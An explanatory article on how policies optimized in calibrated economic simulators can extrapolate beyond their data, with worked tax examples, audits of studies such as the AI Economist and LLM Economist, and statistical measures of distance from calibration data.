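# Economic policies optimized in simulation that leave the simulator's calibrated range

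## How an optimized policy leaves the data behind

Economists and governments use simulators to compare taxes, subsidies and regulations before anyone enacts them. A simulator is a computer model of an economy whose agents respond to policy. An agent is a simulated person, household, firm or government unit with an income, perhaps some savings, and a rule for deciding how much to work, spend or invest. Policy levers are the quantities a government can set, such as a tax rate or a subsidy per unit of output. An analyst can change a lever, run the simulator and see what happens to output, tax revenue or inequality. The analyst can also use a policy designer, which is an optimizer, often a learning algorithm, that searches for the policy that scores best in the simulator.

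A simulator has parameters that nobody can observe directly, such as how strongly people dislike an extra hour of work. Calibration means choosing their values so that the simulator's output matches observed data, and *Large Population Models* (2025), a paper on agent-based simulation, gives a similar definition. For example, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, built a simulator of the United States economy. They trained household agents on consumer-survey records from 2014 to 2018, so that the agents' spending and hours of work resembled those of real households. They tried about 500 settings of the remaining parameters and kept the one whose economic output, consumption, debt and wages came closest to the national figures for 2015 to 2019.

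The data used to fit a simulator cover only some policies and economic conditions. These make up the simulator's calibrated range, which statisticians call the support. Predicting for policies or conditions outside that range is extrapolation.

After calibrating the simulator, Mi and colleagues used a language model to design tax policies. It proposed policies, tested them in the simulator and picked one based on the results. When the goal was GDP, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes than it chose without the simulator. Simulated households worked 13.29% more hours, and by 2025 simulated GDP was 8.89% higher, or 10.29% higher in a variant with an epidemic. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed the policy's true outcome, because no government adopted it. The GDP gain also depends on the longer hours, and changes in hours were what the household agents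 predicted worst. On survey records from 2020 to 2024, the typical error for hours was 94% of the standard deviation of the observed changes, which is hardly better than guessing the average change for every household. The fit to past data therefore gives little reason to trust the tax advice, though it may still be right.

For income tax, two quantities matter most. The marginal tax rate is the share of the next unit of income that is paid in tax. The elasticity of taxable income is the percentage change in reported income when the share kept after tax rises by one percent. Someone with a marginal rate of 40% keeps 60 cents of the next dollar. Cutting the rate to 39.4% raises this by one percent, to 60.6 cents, and with an elasticity of 0.25 the person's reported income grows by 0.25%. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2010),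 a survey of studies based on tax returns, puts the middle of the published estimates at about 0.25.

### Behaviour under a different policy

The best-known statement of the difficulty is the Lucas critique in macroeconomics, which holds that behaviour estimated under one policy may change under another. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas pointed out that the equations of an economic model summarize people's decisions, which depend on the policies they expect, so a change of policy will change the equations. One of his examples was a tax credit for business investment. The standard estimates treated the credit as permanent, but firms that know it is temporary will hurry to invest while it lasts. In Lucas's rough calculation, a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one has about four and a half times the effect that the standard method gives.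 He concluded that neither a good fit to past data nor good short-term forecasting makes a model's comparisons between policies valid. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts the same limit for its own method, which builds on responses estimated from past data. Once people notice that policy departs systematically from its old pattern, they adjust, and the estimated responses no longer hold.

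Simulators with agents partly answer the Lucas critique, since the agents can change their decisions when the policy changes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), in which a learning algorithm sets tax rates for simulated workers, says that its framework does not suffer from the critique. This seems too strong as a general claim. Agents adapt using the preferences and options that a modeller gave them, and where these were calibrated, they were based on people living under the policies of the time. A simulator can still go wrong in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

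An optimized policy can leave the data behind when the designer sets a policy variable to a value that nobody in the data faced. Saez and colleagues warn that a person's elasticity (how strongly they respond to tax rates) may not be constant, so an estimate made near current tax rates may not apply to a large change. The elasticity also depends on the deductions and loopholes in the tax code, so it is not a fixed fact about preferences. Small departures from the data are often harmless. In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, arpitrage and Imas trained a neural network on data from a simulated economy, then tested it on parameter settings absent from the training. The network tracked output, inflation and interest rates closely. It usually got the direction of a shock's first effects right, but not the path that followed. They leave open whether its predictions would remain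 accurate under an extreme change of policy.

A policy can also shift the conditions that agents face away from those in the calibration data, even when every lever is set to a familiar value (policy-induced distribution shift). Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in the working-paper version of the same survey, describe how this can happen through wages. A lower tax on high incomes may draw more work from people in highly paid occupations, and the extra supply can lower their pre-tax wages while wages in other occupations rise. Households then make decisions at wages that the survey data may not contain. Keeping a policy in place for a long time can also shift conditions. A 45% tax rate that lasts two years leaves fortunes roughly unchanged, but the same rate kept for thirty years may change how much wealth people hold and who holds it. Saez and colleagues note that studies of taxable income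 mostly follow responses for one to five years, and that a new long-run distribution of wealth might take decades or generations to emerge.

People may also respond to a policy in ways the simulator does not contain. Economists call each way of responding a behavioural margin. Working less is one, and Saez and colleagues list others, including changing career, taking pay in a different form or at a different time, and evading tax. Some margins are barely used until a policy crosses a threshold. The United States tax reform of 1986 cut the top tax rate on individuals below the rate on corporations, and much business activity then moved into legal forms whose profits count as the owners' personal income. A simulator calibrated to earlier years, with agents who could only choose their hours, could not have produced that response.

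An extreme policy will usually involve all of this at once. The example below uses a single lever to show that calibration can fail to determine the answer even when the model has no missing margins and the data have no noise.

### Two simulators with the same past

Suppose a country has a flat income tax, so everyone's marginal rate is t. Over the years the rate has varied between 20% and 45%, and today it is 40%. The government wants as much revenue as possible. In the data, reported income follows the formula (1−t)^0.25, in units where income would be 1 with no tax. The exponent, 0.25, is the elasticity.

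Simulator A keeps the elasticity at 0.25 at every tax rate. Revenue is the tax rate times reported income, or t × (1−t)^0.25. At today's 40% rate, revenue is 0.40 × 0.880 = 0.352. A small increase in t raises revenue in proportion to the income people already report, but loses some because they then report less. Revenue is highest where the gain and the loss balance. With a constant elasticity e, this happens when 1−t = e × t, which gives t = 1/(1+e). Saez and colleagues give the same formula for a flat tax. With e = 0.25, the best rate is 1/1.25, or 80%. Revenue at that rate is 0.80 × 0.669 = 0.535, which is 52% more than today.

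Simulator B is identical to A up to a rate of 45%. Above that, its elasticity is 1, so reported income falls in proportion to the share people keep. Income at rate t is then 0.861 × (1−t)/0.55, where 0.861 is income at a 45% rate in both simulators and 0.55 is the share kept at that rate, so the two parts of the curve meet. At 80%, income in Simulator B is 0.861 × 0.20/0.55 = 0.313 and revenue is 0.80 × 0.313 = 0.251, about 29% less than today. Revenue in B is highest at a rate of 1/(1+1), or 50%, where it is 0.50 × 0.783 = 0.391, 11% more than today.

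| Tax rate | Income, A | Income, B | Revenue against today, A | Revenue against today, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.946 | −46% | −46% |
| 40% (today) | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.861 | 0.861 | +10% | +10% |
| 50% | 0.841 | 0.783 | +19% | +11% |
| 60% | 0.795 | 0.626 | +36% | +7% |
| 70% | 0.740 | 0.470 | +47% | −7% |
| 80% | 0.669 | 0.313 | +52% | −29% |

The sudden bend in simulator B need not fall exactly where the data stop, since the data would not reveal a bend at 48% or 55% either. A response might also strengthen at high rates for ordinary reasons. Hiring an adviser or setting up a company, for instance, has a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only when it saves more than that in tax. Nothing in the example gives the government reason to think either simulator is more likely to be right than the other.

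Real calculations also produce jumps close in size to the one from 40% to 80%. Saez and colleagues put the combined top marginal rate in the United States at 42.5% in 2009. They use the top-bracket version of the formula, 1/(1 + a × e), where a measures how quickly incomes thin out above the threshold and was about 1.5. With e = 0.25, the revenue-maximizing top rate is 72.7%, thirty points above the actual rate. Strictly, though, e has to be the elasticity at 72.7%, and their own warning about large changes applies to a step of that size.

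### Why the search ends up where the simulators differ

An optimizer confined to rates between 20% and 45% would choose 45%, and A and B would both project a revenue gain of about 10%. Revenue is still rising at 45% in both simulators, so an unconfined search continues to higher rates. In A, revenue keeps rising up to a rate of 80%. About 10 points of the projected 52% gain therefore rest on tax rates that the country has tried, and about 42 rest on extrapolation. The simulator's output does not mark where extrapolation begins, and A's revenue curve is as smooth at 60% as at 30%.

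A more general reason to expect this is that every simulator has errors, some of which make a policy look better than it is and others worse. Either kind may affect a policy that a finance ministry proposes for its own reasons, but a policy that wins a search over thousands of candidates is chosen for its simulated score, which can be high because the simulator errs in its favour. Calibration reduces the errors inside the range, where there are observations to check against, so the large errors that remain will mostly be outside it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the same failure in machine learning, and holds that an optimizer will find and exploit even tiny inaccuracies however much data went into the simulator.

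*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite of their true order. If B is the truth, A is exploitable because it ranks an 80% tax above a 40% tax when the 40% tax is better. The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is large, as a continuous range of settings is, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every pair correctly. The theorem applies to a standard class of decision problems with finitely many states. It establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not whether the reversal is harmful or whether a given search will land on it. In the tax example, the reversal is harmful and the search lands on it directly.

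Evidence from robotics suggests that a simulator with better forecasts may not be safer to optimize. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) made 18 modified copies of a published simulator, each of which predicted the robot's motion better than the original at both one step and eight steps ahead. The original had produced controllers that could walk, but 13 of the 18 copies produced controllers that failed. The study covers one robot, tested in a physics model that Singh built and never on hardware, and an economy is very different to simulate. Still, the result is a measured example of what Lucas argued on theoretical grounds, that a model can forecast well without being good for choosing policies.

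### More data from the same range

Collecting more data at tax rates between 20% and 45% would make the estimate of the elasticity in that range more precise, but it would not show whether the elasticity stays the same at higher rates. Suppose a small sample puts the elasticity in that range at 0.25, give or take 0.10. An analyst who assumes a constant elasticity would then place the best tax rate between 74% and 87%. A sample large enough to cut the margin to 0.01 would narrow this to between 79.4% and 80.6%, but revenue at 80% would still be 29% below today's if B is true.

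A and B make the same prediction for every rate up to 45%, so a new tax return filed at one of those rates is equally probable under both, however noisy the returns are. Someone who thought A twice as likely as B before seeing a million such returns should still think so afterwards. More data can reduce sampling error, but A and B disagree only about rates above 45%, where there is no data.

An observation at a rate above 45% would be more useful than the million returns. At a rate of 50%, reported income is 0.841 in Simulator A and 0.783 in Simulator B, a gap of 7%, and a year or two at that rate might be enough to show which is closer. But even if income came out at 0.841, a third simulator whose elasticity jumps at 55% would also fit all the data, and the search in Simulator A would again stop at 80%.

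## Auditing a learned policy: what was calibrated and what was assumed

An audit can record where a simulator's data run out, using four entries for each policy lever, in this order:

1. the range of values that the policy designer may choose from
2. the range that occurred in the calibration data
3. the value that the designer chose
4. whether the modellers estimated the response to the lever or assumed it.

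A response counts as estimated if the lever varied in the data and the modellers fitted the response to that data. It counts as assumed if it comes from a formula or number they chose without such data. For the flat tax in Simulator A, the entries are 0 to 100%, 20 to 45%, 80%, and "estimated up to 45%, assumed above".

The last entry usually takes the most work, because a lever often acts through several steps. For example, a federal payment to a state may change the state's rules, which change how many people work, which changes output. There may be data to support one of these steps but not another, so each step needs its own entry.

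### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist with two-level reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that score well. At one level, simulated workers learn to earn a living under the current taxes, while at the other, a policy designer learns which taxes give the best result once the workers have adjusted.

The main simulator is a small trading economy with four or ten workers who move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses. Each house pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the designer sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, and the government later shares the revenue equally among the workers.

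Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with the Saez tax, a schedule Emmanuel Saez derived from the distribution of incomes and the elasticity of taxable income. With four workers, the learned taxes did 8% better on a welfare measure that gives extra weight to people with low incomes, and 12% better on equality multiplied by total income. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The designer could set any tax rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of five points. There is no range of observed tax rates to compare this with because, as Zheng and colleagues state in the 2021 version of the paper, they used no outside datasets. They did adjust skills and the penalty for effort until simulated incomes roughly followed the shape of the United States income distribution in 2018. In the four-worker economy, the designer set its highest rates on middle incomes of 39 to 160 coins and its lowest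 rates on the brackets on either side. The workers' response to these rates follows from an assumed formula for their utility (a score for how well off they are), which rises with money at a diminishing rate and falls with effort, and from an assumed, fixed amount of effort for each action. Building a house, for example, takes ten times as much effort as taking a step.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the economy under a series of flat taxes to measure how strongly the workers respond, and found an elasticity of about 0.87. This is more than three times the usual estimate of 0.25 for real taxpayers, and it would lower the revenue-maximizing flat tax from 80% to 53%. They did not set the elasticity directly, and they count its emergence from the workers' behaviour as a strength. But it depends on the effort costs they chose, and other costs could have given roughly the same income distribution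 with a different elasticity.

Even an elasticity measured inside the simulator did not produce the best Saez tax there. The tax performed best with an assumed elasticity of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the effects of trade between workers, which the Saez formula leaves out. When the tax on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the poorest workers earn less even though their own tax rate has not changed.

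They also tried the designer on a simpler economy in which 100 workers each choose their hours once. The Saez formula is correct there, and the learned rates came close to it. This is good evidence that the search works, but not evidence of how real workers respond to taxes, because the model assumes that response. Each worker's utility is take-home income minus a cost proportional to hours^3.5. Someone with hourly wage w who keeps a share 1−t of it will work until (1−t) × w equals the marginal cost of working, which is proportional to hours^2.5. Hours are therefore proportional to ((1−t) × w)^(1/2.5), so the elasticity is the same at every tax rate, as in Simulator A, but with a different value of 1/2.5, or 0.4.

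### Does relearning answer the Lucas critique?

Zheng and colleagues' claim that their framework escapes the Lucas critique has some merit. Early in training the designer sets nearly random rates, so the workers practise under a wide range of schedules before the designer starts to optimize. They learn how to respond to a 90% rate from experience with high rates, so their response does not have to be extrapolated from their behaviour at 30%.

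High earners also learned, though nobody had programmed them to, to earn a lot in some years and little in others, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. They did not do this under a progressive schedule modelled on the American one. An equation fitted to their behaviour under that schedule would therefore have missed it, which is the kind of failure that Lucas described.

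Relearning helps with real taxes only if the parts of the simulator that stay fixed also describe real people correctly: the utility formula, with the same curvature for everyone, the skills, the effort costs and the list of 50 possible actions. Simulated workers could shift income between years by choosing when to work, but they could not hide income from the government because no action on the list allows it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly says that the ranking of the learned taxes against the alternatives holds only if people have no responses outside the modelled actions, and that it also depends on the chosen measure of welfare.

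Training with random taxes exposes simulated workers to a wider range of rates, but it adds no observations of real workers at those rates. Zheng and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper, saying that the simulation lacks grounding in real-world data and that its results are not ready to become policy.

### The COVID-19 study

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applies the same framework to US pandemic policy, this time with real data. The agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Each sets a stringency level between 0 and 100%, which summarizes how many restrictions are in force and how strict they are. The policy designer is the federal government, which sets a daily payment per person. Every government tries to maximize its own welfare score, a weighted sum of a health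 index based on deaths and an economic index based on output.

Trott and colleagues fitted the simulator to data up to November 2020 and used December to tune it. They then ran it under the restrictions that states had imposed and compared the results with what happened, including in the first four months of 2021. The simulator accounted for 80% of the variance in unemployment in 2020 and 54% in 2021, and for 39% and 35% of the variance in deaths. The fit to deaths is modest, but it hardly worsened in 2021. The 2021 test covers the policies that governments followed, so it cannot show how well the simulator predicts the results of the learned policies.

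The learned restrictions were stricter at the start of the pandemic and loosened sooner. In the simulation they caused more unemployment on average and considerably fewer deaths. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and welfare was higher in 33 of the 51 states. The federal government actually paid out $630 billion, while the learned policy spent $35 billion.

| Lever | Allowed | In the data | Chosen | Response |
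|---|---|---|---|---|
| State restrictions | 0 to 100%, in ten levels | The levels states imposed in 2020 | Stricter at first, then looser sooner | Slope estimated, straight line assumed |
| Federal payments | $0 to $55 per person per day | $630 billion, or about $5 per person per day | $35 billion, or about 26 cents per person per day | Assumed |

(The daily averages spread the totals over 330 million people and the 404 days of the analysis.)

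In the simulator, a state's transmission rate is a constant plus a slope multiplied by the stringency of its restrictions 29 days earlier. Trott and colleagues estimated the slope for each state and chose 29 days because the correlation was strongest at that delay. They assumed this relationship is linear, so ten more points of stringency lower transmission by the same amount whether they are the first restrictions or the last, and whether people have lived with restrictions for a month or a year. They acknowledge that people may comply less as they tire. The learned policy also imposed strict levels at different times from the real one, so even a level that appears in the data may have been used at a stage of the pandemic when no state had tried it.

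The welfare scale depends on extrapolation. The health index is 0 and the economic index is 1 in a simulated country that stays fully open, and the values are reversed in one that stays fully closed. No state kept every restriction at its maximum from March 2020 to April 2021. Trott and colleagues also used the two extremes to infer how much each government cares about health. They drew a curve of possible outcomes through both extremes and the simulated result of the real policy, then chose the weight on health that would make the real policy the best point on the curve.

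**Payments.** The data contain even less about the response to federal payments. In the simulator, each dollar paid to a state adds a dollar to its output, on top of what its workers produce. The payment does not lead anyone to spend more, stay at home or turn down a job, and it does not appear in the equations for infections or unemployment. It affects infections and unemployment only by changing what the state government decides to do.

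The economic index is built on the formula 2 − 1/x, where x is a state's output as a share of its normal output. A small gain in output is therefore worth 1/x² times its size. At 90% of normal output, this multiplier is 1/0.81, or 1.23. The largest payment, $55 a day, adds about 30% of normal output and would bring the state to 120%, where the multiplier is 1/1.44, or 0.69. With that payment, output lost by closing businesses counts 44% less than it would without it, so the state closes more of them. Governors may think roughly this way, but the strength of the effect comes from the formula, which Trott and colleagues did not fit to any record of how governors reacted to federal money.

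The cost of the payments is also assumed. Federal output includes the payments as part of each state's output, then subtracts c dollars for every dollar paid, where c is at least 1 and represents the cost of borrowing. The net charge is therefore only c − 1 dollars per dollar paid. A $4.4 trillion programme would lower federal output by $440 billion if c were 1.1, and by nothing if c were 1. The paper gives no value for c.

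Trott and colleagues also trained the policy with a federal objective that quadrupled the ratio of the weight on health to the weight on the economy. The designer then used payments to get states to impose stricter rules, and spent $4.4 trillion on average. The real programme was 18 times the size of the first learned programme and a seventh the size of the second. A policy can reasonably change when priorities change, but the only observed programme is far in size from both learned ones, and the effect of moving towards either is assumed.

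Trott and colleagues attribute the 4.7% gain to a better balance between unemployment and deaths and to the very low payments, but they don't say how much each contributed. Any part of the gain that came from the low payments depends on the simulator's assumption that payments benefit the country only through their face value and their influence on state governments. The simulator leaves out other possible benefits, such as keeping families fed or shops open.

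Trott and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the model "extrapolates the behavior of unemployment and transmission rates" to situations nobody has seen, and that no data can rule out a spurious correlation between restrictions and outcomes. They recommend continual recalibration in any real use, and they do not endorse the learned policies for actual policymaking.

### Changing the size of a response but not its shape

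Trott and colleagues tested whether errors in calibration would overturn the result by multiplying the effect of restrictions on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and their effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The learned policies outperformed the real ones under most combinations and fell behind only when the changes to both effects were large. This is evidence that the gain does not depend on getting the two effect sizes exactly right.

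The test is much less informative about extrapolation, because rescaling a straight line leaves it straight. Suppose that no state in the data went above a stringency of 70%. The line implies that going from 70% to 100% lowers transmission by three-sevenths as much as going from 0 to 70% did, and multiplying the slope by 0.85 or 1.15 doesn't change that fraction. If the last restrictions achieve nothing, because everyone willing to stay at home is already there, the true fraction is zero. No factor in the test comes close to reproducing this. Only a factor of zero would remove the effect of the last restrictions, and it would also remove the effect of the restrictions that states actually imposed.

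The same thing happens in the tax example. Multiplying Simulator A's elasticity by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 gives best rates between 73% and 89%, never Simulator B's 50%. Trott and colleagues mention training the designer on many altered simulators as one remedy, but this would have the same limitation if every alteration were a rescaling.

The test also did not vary the curvature of the economic index, the cost of borrowing or the assumption that a payment is simply output. These all affect payments, where the learned policy departs furthest from the data. The comparison was also uneven, because the learned policies adjusted to the altered infections and unemployment while the real policies stayed as they were in 2020 and 2021. Real governors would presumably have responded to a faster epidemic.

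### A realistic population with assumed responses

Later systems have tried harder to make the simulated population resemble a real one. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers with a language model, Llama 3.1. It draws their skills from a distribution fitted to incomes in the 2023 American Community Survey, a large census survey. The fit is close from very low incomes to very high ones. Each worker also has a short biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success.

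Matching incomes in this way calibrates the population but not its response to tax. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 under a flat tax of 40%, and income is proportional to (1−t)^e, where t is the tax rate and e is the elasticity. With no tax, the worker would earn $56,800 if e is 0.25 and $83,300 if e is 1. A modeller can pick either elasticity and then set the worker's skill so that income at the 40% rate is $50,000. Doing the same for everyone reproduces the whole income distribution exactly under either elasticity. But at a tax rate of 80%, this worker would earn $38,000 if e is 0.25 and $16,700 if e is 1.

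The gap is wider than the one between Simulators A and B, whose predictions at least matched at every tax rate in the data. A survey of incomes in a single year is not enough to determine how people would respond to even a small tax change. The people in it face different marginal rates because they earn different amounts, so they probably differ in skill as well.

In the LLM Economist, workers' response to taxes comes from a utility formula and from prompts. The prompts state whether the last change in hours raised or lowered the worker's utility and suggest whether to work more or less next. In the main experiment, the language model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with the taxes. A dissatisfied worker incurs a fixed utility penalty, set so that a misalignment of a single tax bracket halves utility. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied because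 he keeps 68 cents of the next dollar, above his target of 65. A marginal rate slightly above 35% would miss that target. The census survey contains no evidence that entrepreneurs have such a target or that missing it matters so much.

The designer may move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 points per tax year, so within a few simulated years the tax schedule can be far from any that Americans have lived under. Its taxes raised welfare by 93% over the current federal rates, and a grid search started from its solution raised welfare by 114%. Karten and colleagues report that, for a typical worker, the final taxes removed almost all of the dissatisfaction penalty. Some of the 93% gain therefore likely comes from removing a penalty that the researchers had added to the model.

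They also argue that regular elections, in which workers vote on who sets the taxes, mitigate the Lucas critique by letting the rules evolve with the economy. This doesn't seem to address the critique, because elections change who chooses the policy, but the workers' responses to it still come from the same formula and prompts.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, went further and left the responses almost entirely to a language model. Every month, the model reads a description of each of 50 simulated households' job, savings, prices and tax rates. It returns one number between 0 and 1 for the household's willingness to work and another for the share of its money it will spend. The designer is also a language model, and its prompt gives it total freedom to set any rate from 0 to 100%. But in the sample printed in the paper, it chose rates rising from 10% to 45%, compared with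 10% to 37% in the American schedule it started from. The first three entries of the audit would reveal little wrong with those rates, but the fourth shows that the households' response is assumed even at today's rates.

Both Wang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues simulated an economy with no taxes, and their results show how much the assumption matters. In the AI Economist, the untaxed economy always had the highest productivity, because workers kept everything they earned. In *TaxAgent*, it had the lowest, along with unemployment above 10%. The comparison is rough, because one paper measures productivity by total income and the other by average wealth. But if abolishing taxes makes people richer in one simulator and poorer in another, the best tax rate in either depends mostly on how that simulator models behaviour.

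TaxAI is another simulator in which households and a government learn together. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes its policy levers: a progressive income tax, a wealth tax, a flat consumption tax, and government spending. The paper then adds a basic income, which the learning algorithm sets together with the taxes. Each lever needs its own row in the audit, because good estimates of how people respond to income tax would not show how they respond to a wealth tax, let alone to a basic income in a country that has never paid one.

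### Simulators from 2026

Newer work has begun to fit responses too. Mi and colleagues trained their simulated households to match both the levels of each household's spending and hours and how these changed between two surveys, because a rule fitted only to levels may reproduce what people do but fail to predict how they adjust. Changes are the right target, although most changes in a household's hours between surveys probably have little to do with tax. The results also show that a model can fit levels well and changes poorly. The simulated and observed distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%, which is very good for a population, but the model predicted changes in hours poorly, and the projected gain in GDP depends on those changes.

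*S²-MAS* (2026) simulates its households under a real reform. In October 2018, China raised the amount of monthly wage income exempt from tax from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan and revised its tax brackets. The study simulated 1,060 urban households from September to December, with and without the reform, and scored the decision rules against an annual outcome for the same households. It fixed the rules before scoring them, but did not establish that these households were absent from the records used to develop the model. The simulation also treats the reform as a permanent addition to income, so the test concerns how people divide extra money between spending and saving. It does not measure whether they would work more or less at a different marginal tax rate.

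## Measuring how far a policy lies from the calibration data

Comparing one lever at a time shows that an 80% tax is new to a country whose rates have stayed between 20% and 45%. But it can miss a policy that combines familiar settings of several levers in a way that no government has tried. Statisticians have several measures of how far such a policy lies from the data, but the result depends first on what the analyst compares.

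### Levers, conditions and responses

Lever settings are the easiest to compare, because the analyst knows them before running the simulator. But comparing them misses policy-induced distribution shift, such as the change in wealth when a familiar tax rate stays in place for decades. Suppose wealthy households earn 5% a year on their wealth before tax and spend 2% of it. Their wealth grows by 2% a year if the tax on returns is 20%, and by 0.75% if it is 45%. Two years of the 45% tax leave them 2.4% poorer than the 20% tax would have, and thirty years leave them 31% poorer. If wealth in the calibration data was never more than 10% below its path under the 20% tax, these households' wealth falls outside the range of the data in the ninth year.

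The analyst can run the simulator under the candidate policy, record the resulting wages, prices and wealth, and compare their combinations with those in the calibration data. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) points out that changing one variable while holding the rest fixed can be less realistic than changing several that normally move together. If a long-lasting tax lowers wealth, for example, the analyst should test the tax with the lower wealth rather than with today's.

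One weakness of this comparison is that the conditions come from the simulator. A simulator that wrongly holds wages fixed will produce wages like those in the data under any policy. Comparing agents' responses has the same weakness. In Simulator A, reported income lies between 0.861 and 0.946 at the tax rates in the data and falls to 0.669 at a rate of 80%, which is a useful warning. A response like those in the data is much weaker evidence that the simulation is reliable, since the simulator may leave out a way that real people would respond.

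### Range checks and the convex hull

Suppose a government taxes firms' profits and pays them a subsidy for each unit they produce. It has tried four combinations: a 20% tax with no subsidy, 30% with $5, 35% with $20, and 45% with $25. A policy designer now proposes a 22% tax with a $20 subsidy.

A range check tests whether each lever lies between its lowest and highest values in the data. The proposal passes, since its 22% tax is between 20% and 45%, and its $20 subsidy is between $0 and $25. But every generous subsidy in the data came with a tax of at least 35%. Nobody has observed how firms behave when they receive $20 a unit and keep 78% of their profits.

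The convex hull test detects this. The convex hull of the data is the set of all weighted averages of the observed policies, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. With two levers, it is the polygon that has the outermost observations as its corners. King and Zeng follow the usual definition in statistics: a prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and one outside it is extrapolation. The proposal is inside only if some set of weights satisfies all of these:

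- 20w₁ + 30w₂ + 35w₃ + 45w₄ = 22
- 0w₁ + 5w₂ + 20w₃ + 25w₄ = 20
- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1, with no weight below 0

No such weights exist. An average tax of 22% requires most of the weight to be on the 20% tax, which came with no subsidy. No observed subsidy exceeds $1.33 per percentage point of tax above 20%, so a weighted average with a 22% tax cannot have a subsidy above $2.67. The hull covers only a fifth of the combinations that pass both range checks.

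With many levers, working out the shape of the hull becomes impractical, because the number of faces can grow roughly as n^(k/2) for n observations and k variables. King and Zeng avoid this by using a linear programming solver, a standard tool for problems made of linear equations and inequalities, to check only whether any valid weights exist. This takes seconds even with a very large number of variables. Stoll, King and colleagues (2026), in *Software for Evaluating Counterfactuals*, provide the test as free software.

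The hull matters because the data constrain a model much less outside it. Write t for the tax and s for the subsidy, and suppose a modeller adds this term to the simulator's output, where c is any number:

c × (s − 4(t − 20)/3) × (s − 5 − 4(t − 30)/3)

The term is zero at all four observed policies, so the altered simulator fits the data exactly as well as the original. It changes the output by at most 17.4c inside the hull, but by 445c at the proposed policy, about 26 times as much.

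King and Zeng prove a general result of this kind. If two models agree at some point in the data and their outputs change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance, then at a distance D from that point their predictions differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) × D. Simulators A and B agree at a 45% tax. Between 45% and 80%, reported income changes by at most 0.84 per unit of t in A and 1.57 in B, so at 80% the two can differ by at most 2.41 × 0.35, or 0.84. The actual gap is 0.36, so the bound is fairly loose here. The result does not establish that two models diverge outside the data, and the values of L₁ and L₂ outside the data are assumptions that cannot be checked against it.

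The hull test can also pass a policy that it shouldn't. If a country's tax rates have all been near 20% or near 70%, a 45% rate still falls inside the hull. A single wartime year at 90% would also bring in every rate between the usual ones and 90%, which is why King and Zeng recommend dealing with outliers before running the test. The test also gives only a yes or no, so a 22% tax with a $3 subsidy fails just as the $20 proposal does.

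### How much data is nearby

To measure distance by degrees, King and Zeng use a version of the Gower distance. For each variable, they divide the difference between two policies by the variable's range in the data, then average over the K variables:

G² = (1/K) × Σ |xₖ − yₖ| / rₖ

Here x and y are the two policies and rₖ is the range of variable k. A distance of 0.3 means that the policies are on average 30% of the observed range apart. Both ranges in the example are 25 (percentage points for the tax, dollars for the subsidy), which gives these distances from the proposal:

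| Observed policy | Tax gap | Subsidy gap | Gower distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, $0 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 30%, $5 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 35%, $20 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 45%, $25 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

King and Zeng then compute the share of observations whose distance from the proposal is within a threshold called the geometric variability. They describe this threshold as roughly the average distance between all pairs of observations, but their code, in *R/whatif.R*, includes each observation's zero distance from itself in the average and then halves it. The difference matters in a small dataset. In this example, the code's threshold is 0.2125, so no observations count as near the proposal. If the threshold were the plain average over the six pairs, 0.567, all four observations would count. Anyone who reports the share of data nearby should therefore also report the threshold.

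Averaging over levers can also hide an extreme setting. If nine of ten levers match an observed policy exactly and the tenth differs by three times its observed range, the Gower distance is only 0.3.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This measures how far a policy is from the average of the data, taking into account which levers usually move together. In general it is the square root of (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m), where m is the average policy and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each lever varies and how each pair varies together. With two levers, its square is

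D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the levers' distances from their averages in standard deviations and ρ is their correlation. The proposed tax is 1.0 standard deviations below average and the subsidy is 0.6 above, and neither is unusual. But taxes and subsidies have a correlation of 0.94 in the data, so a low tax with a high subsidy is very unusual. The proposal's distance is 4.8, whereas each of the four observed policies is at 1.2.

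The Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single cluster. In the country with tax rates near 20% and near 70%, a rate halfway between the two groups would have a distance of about zero. When there are at least as many levers as observations, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula cannot be used.

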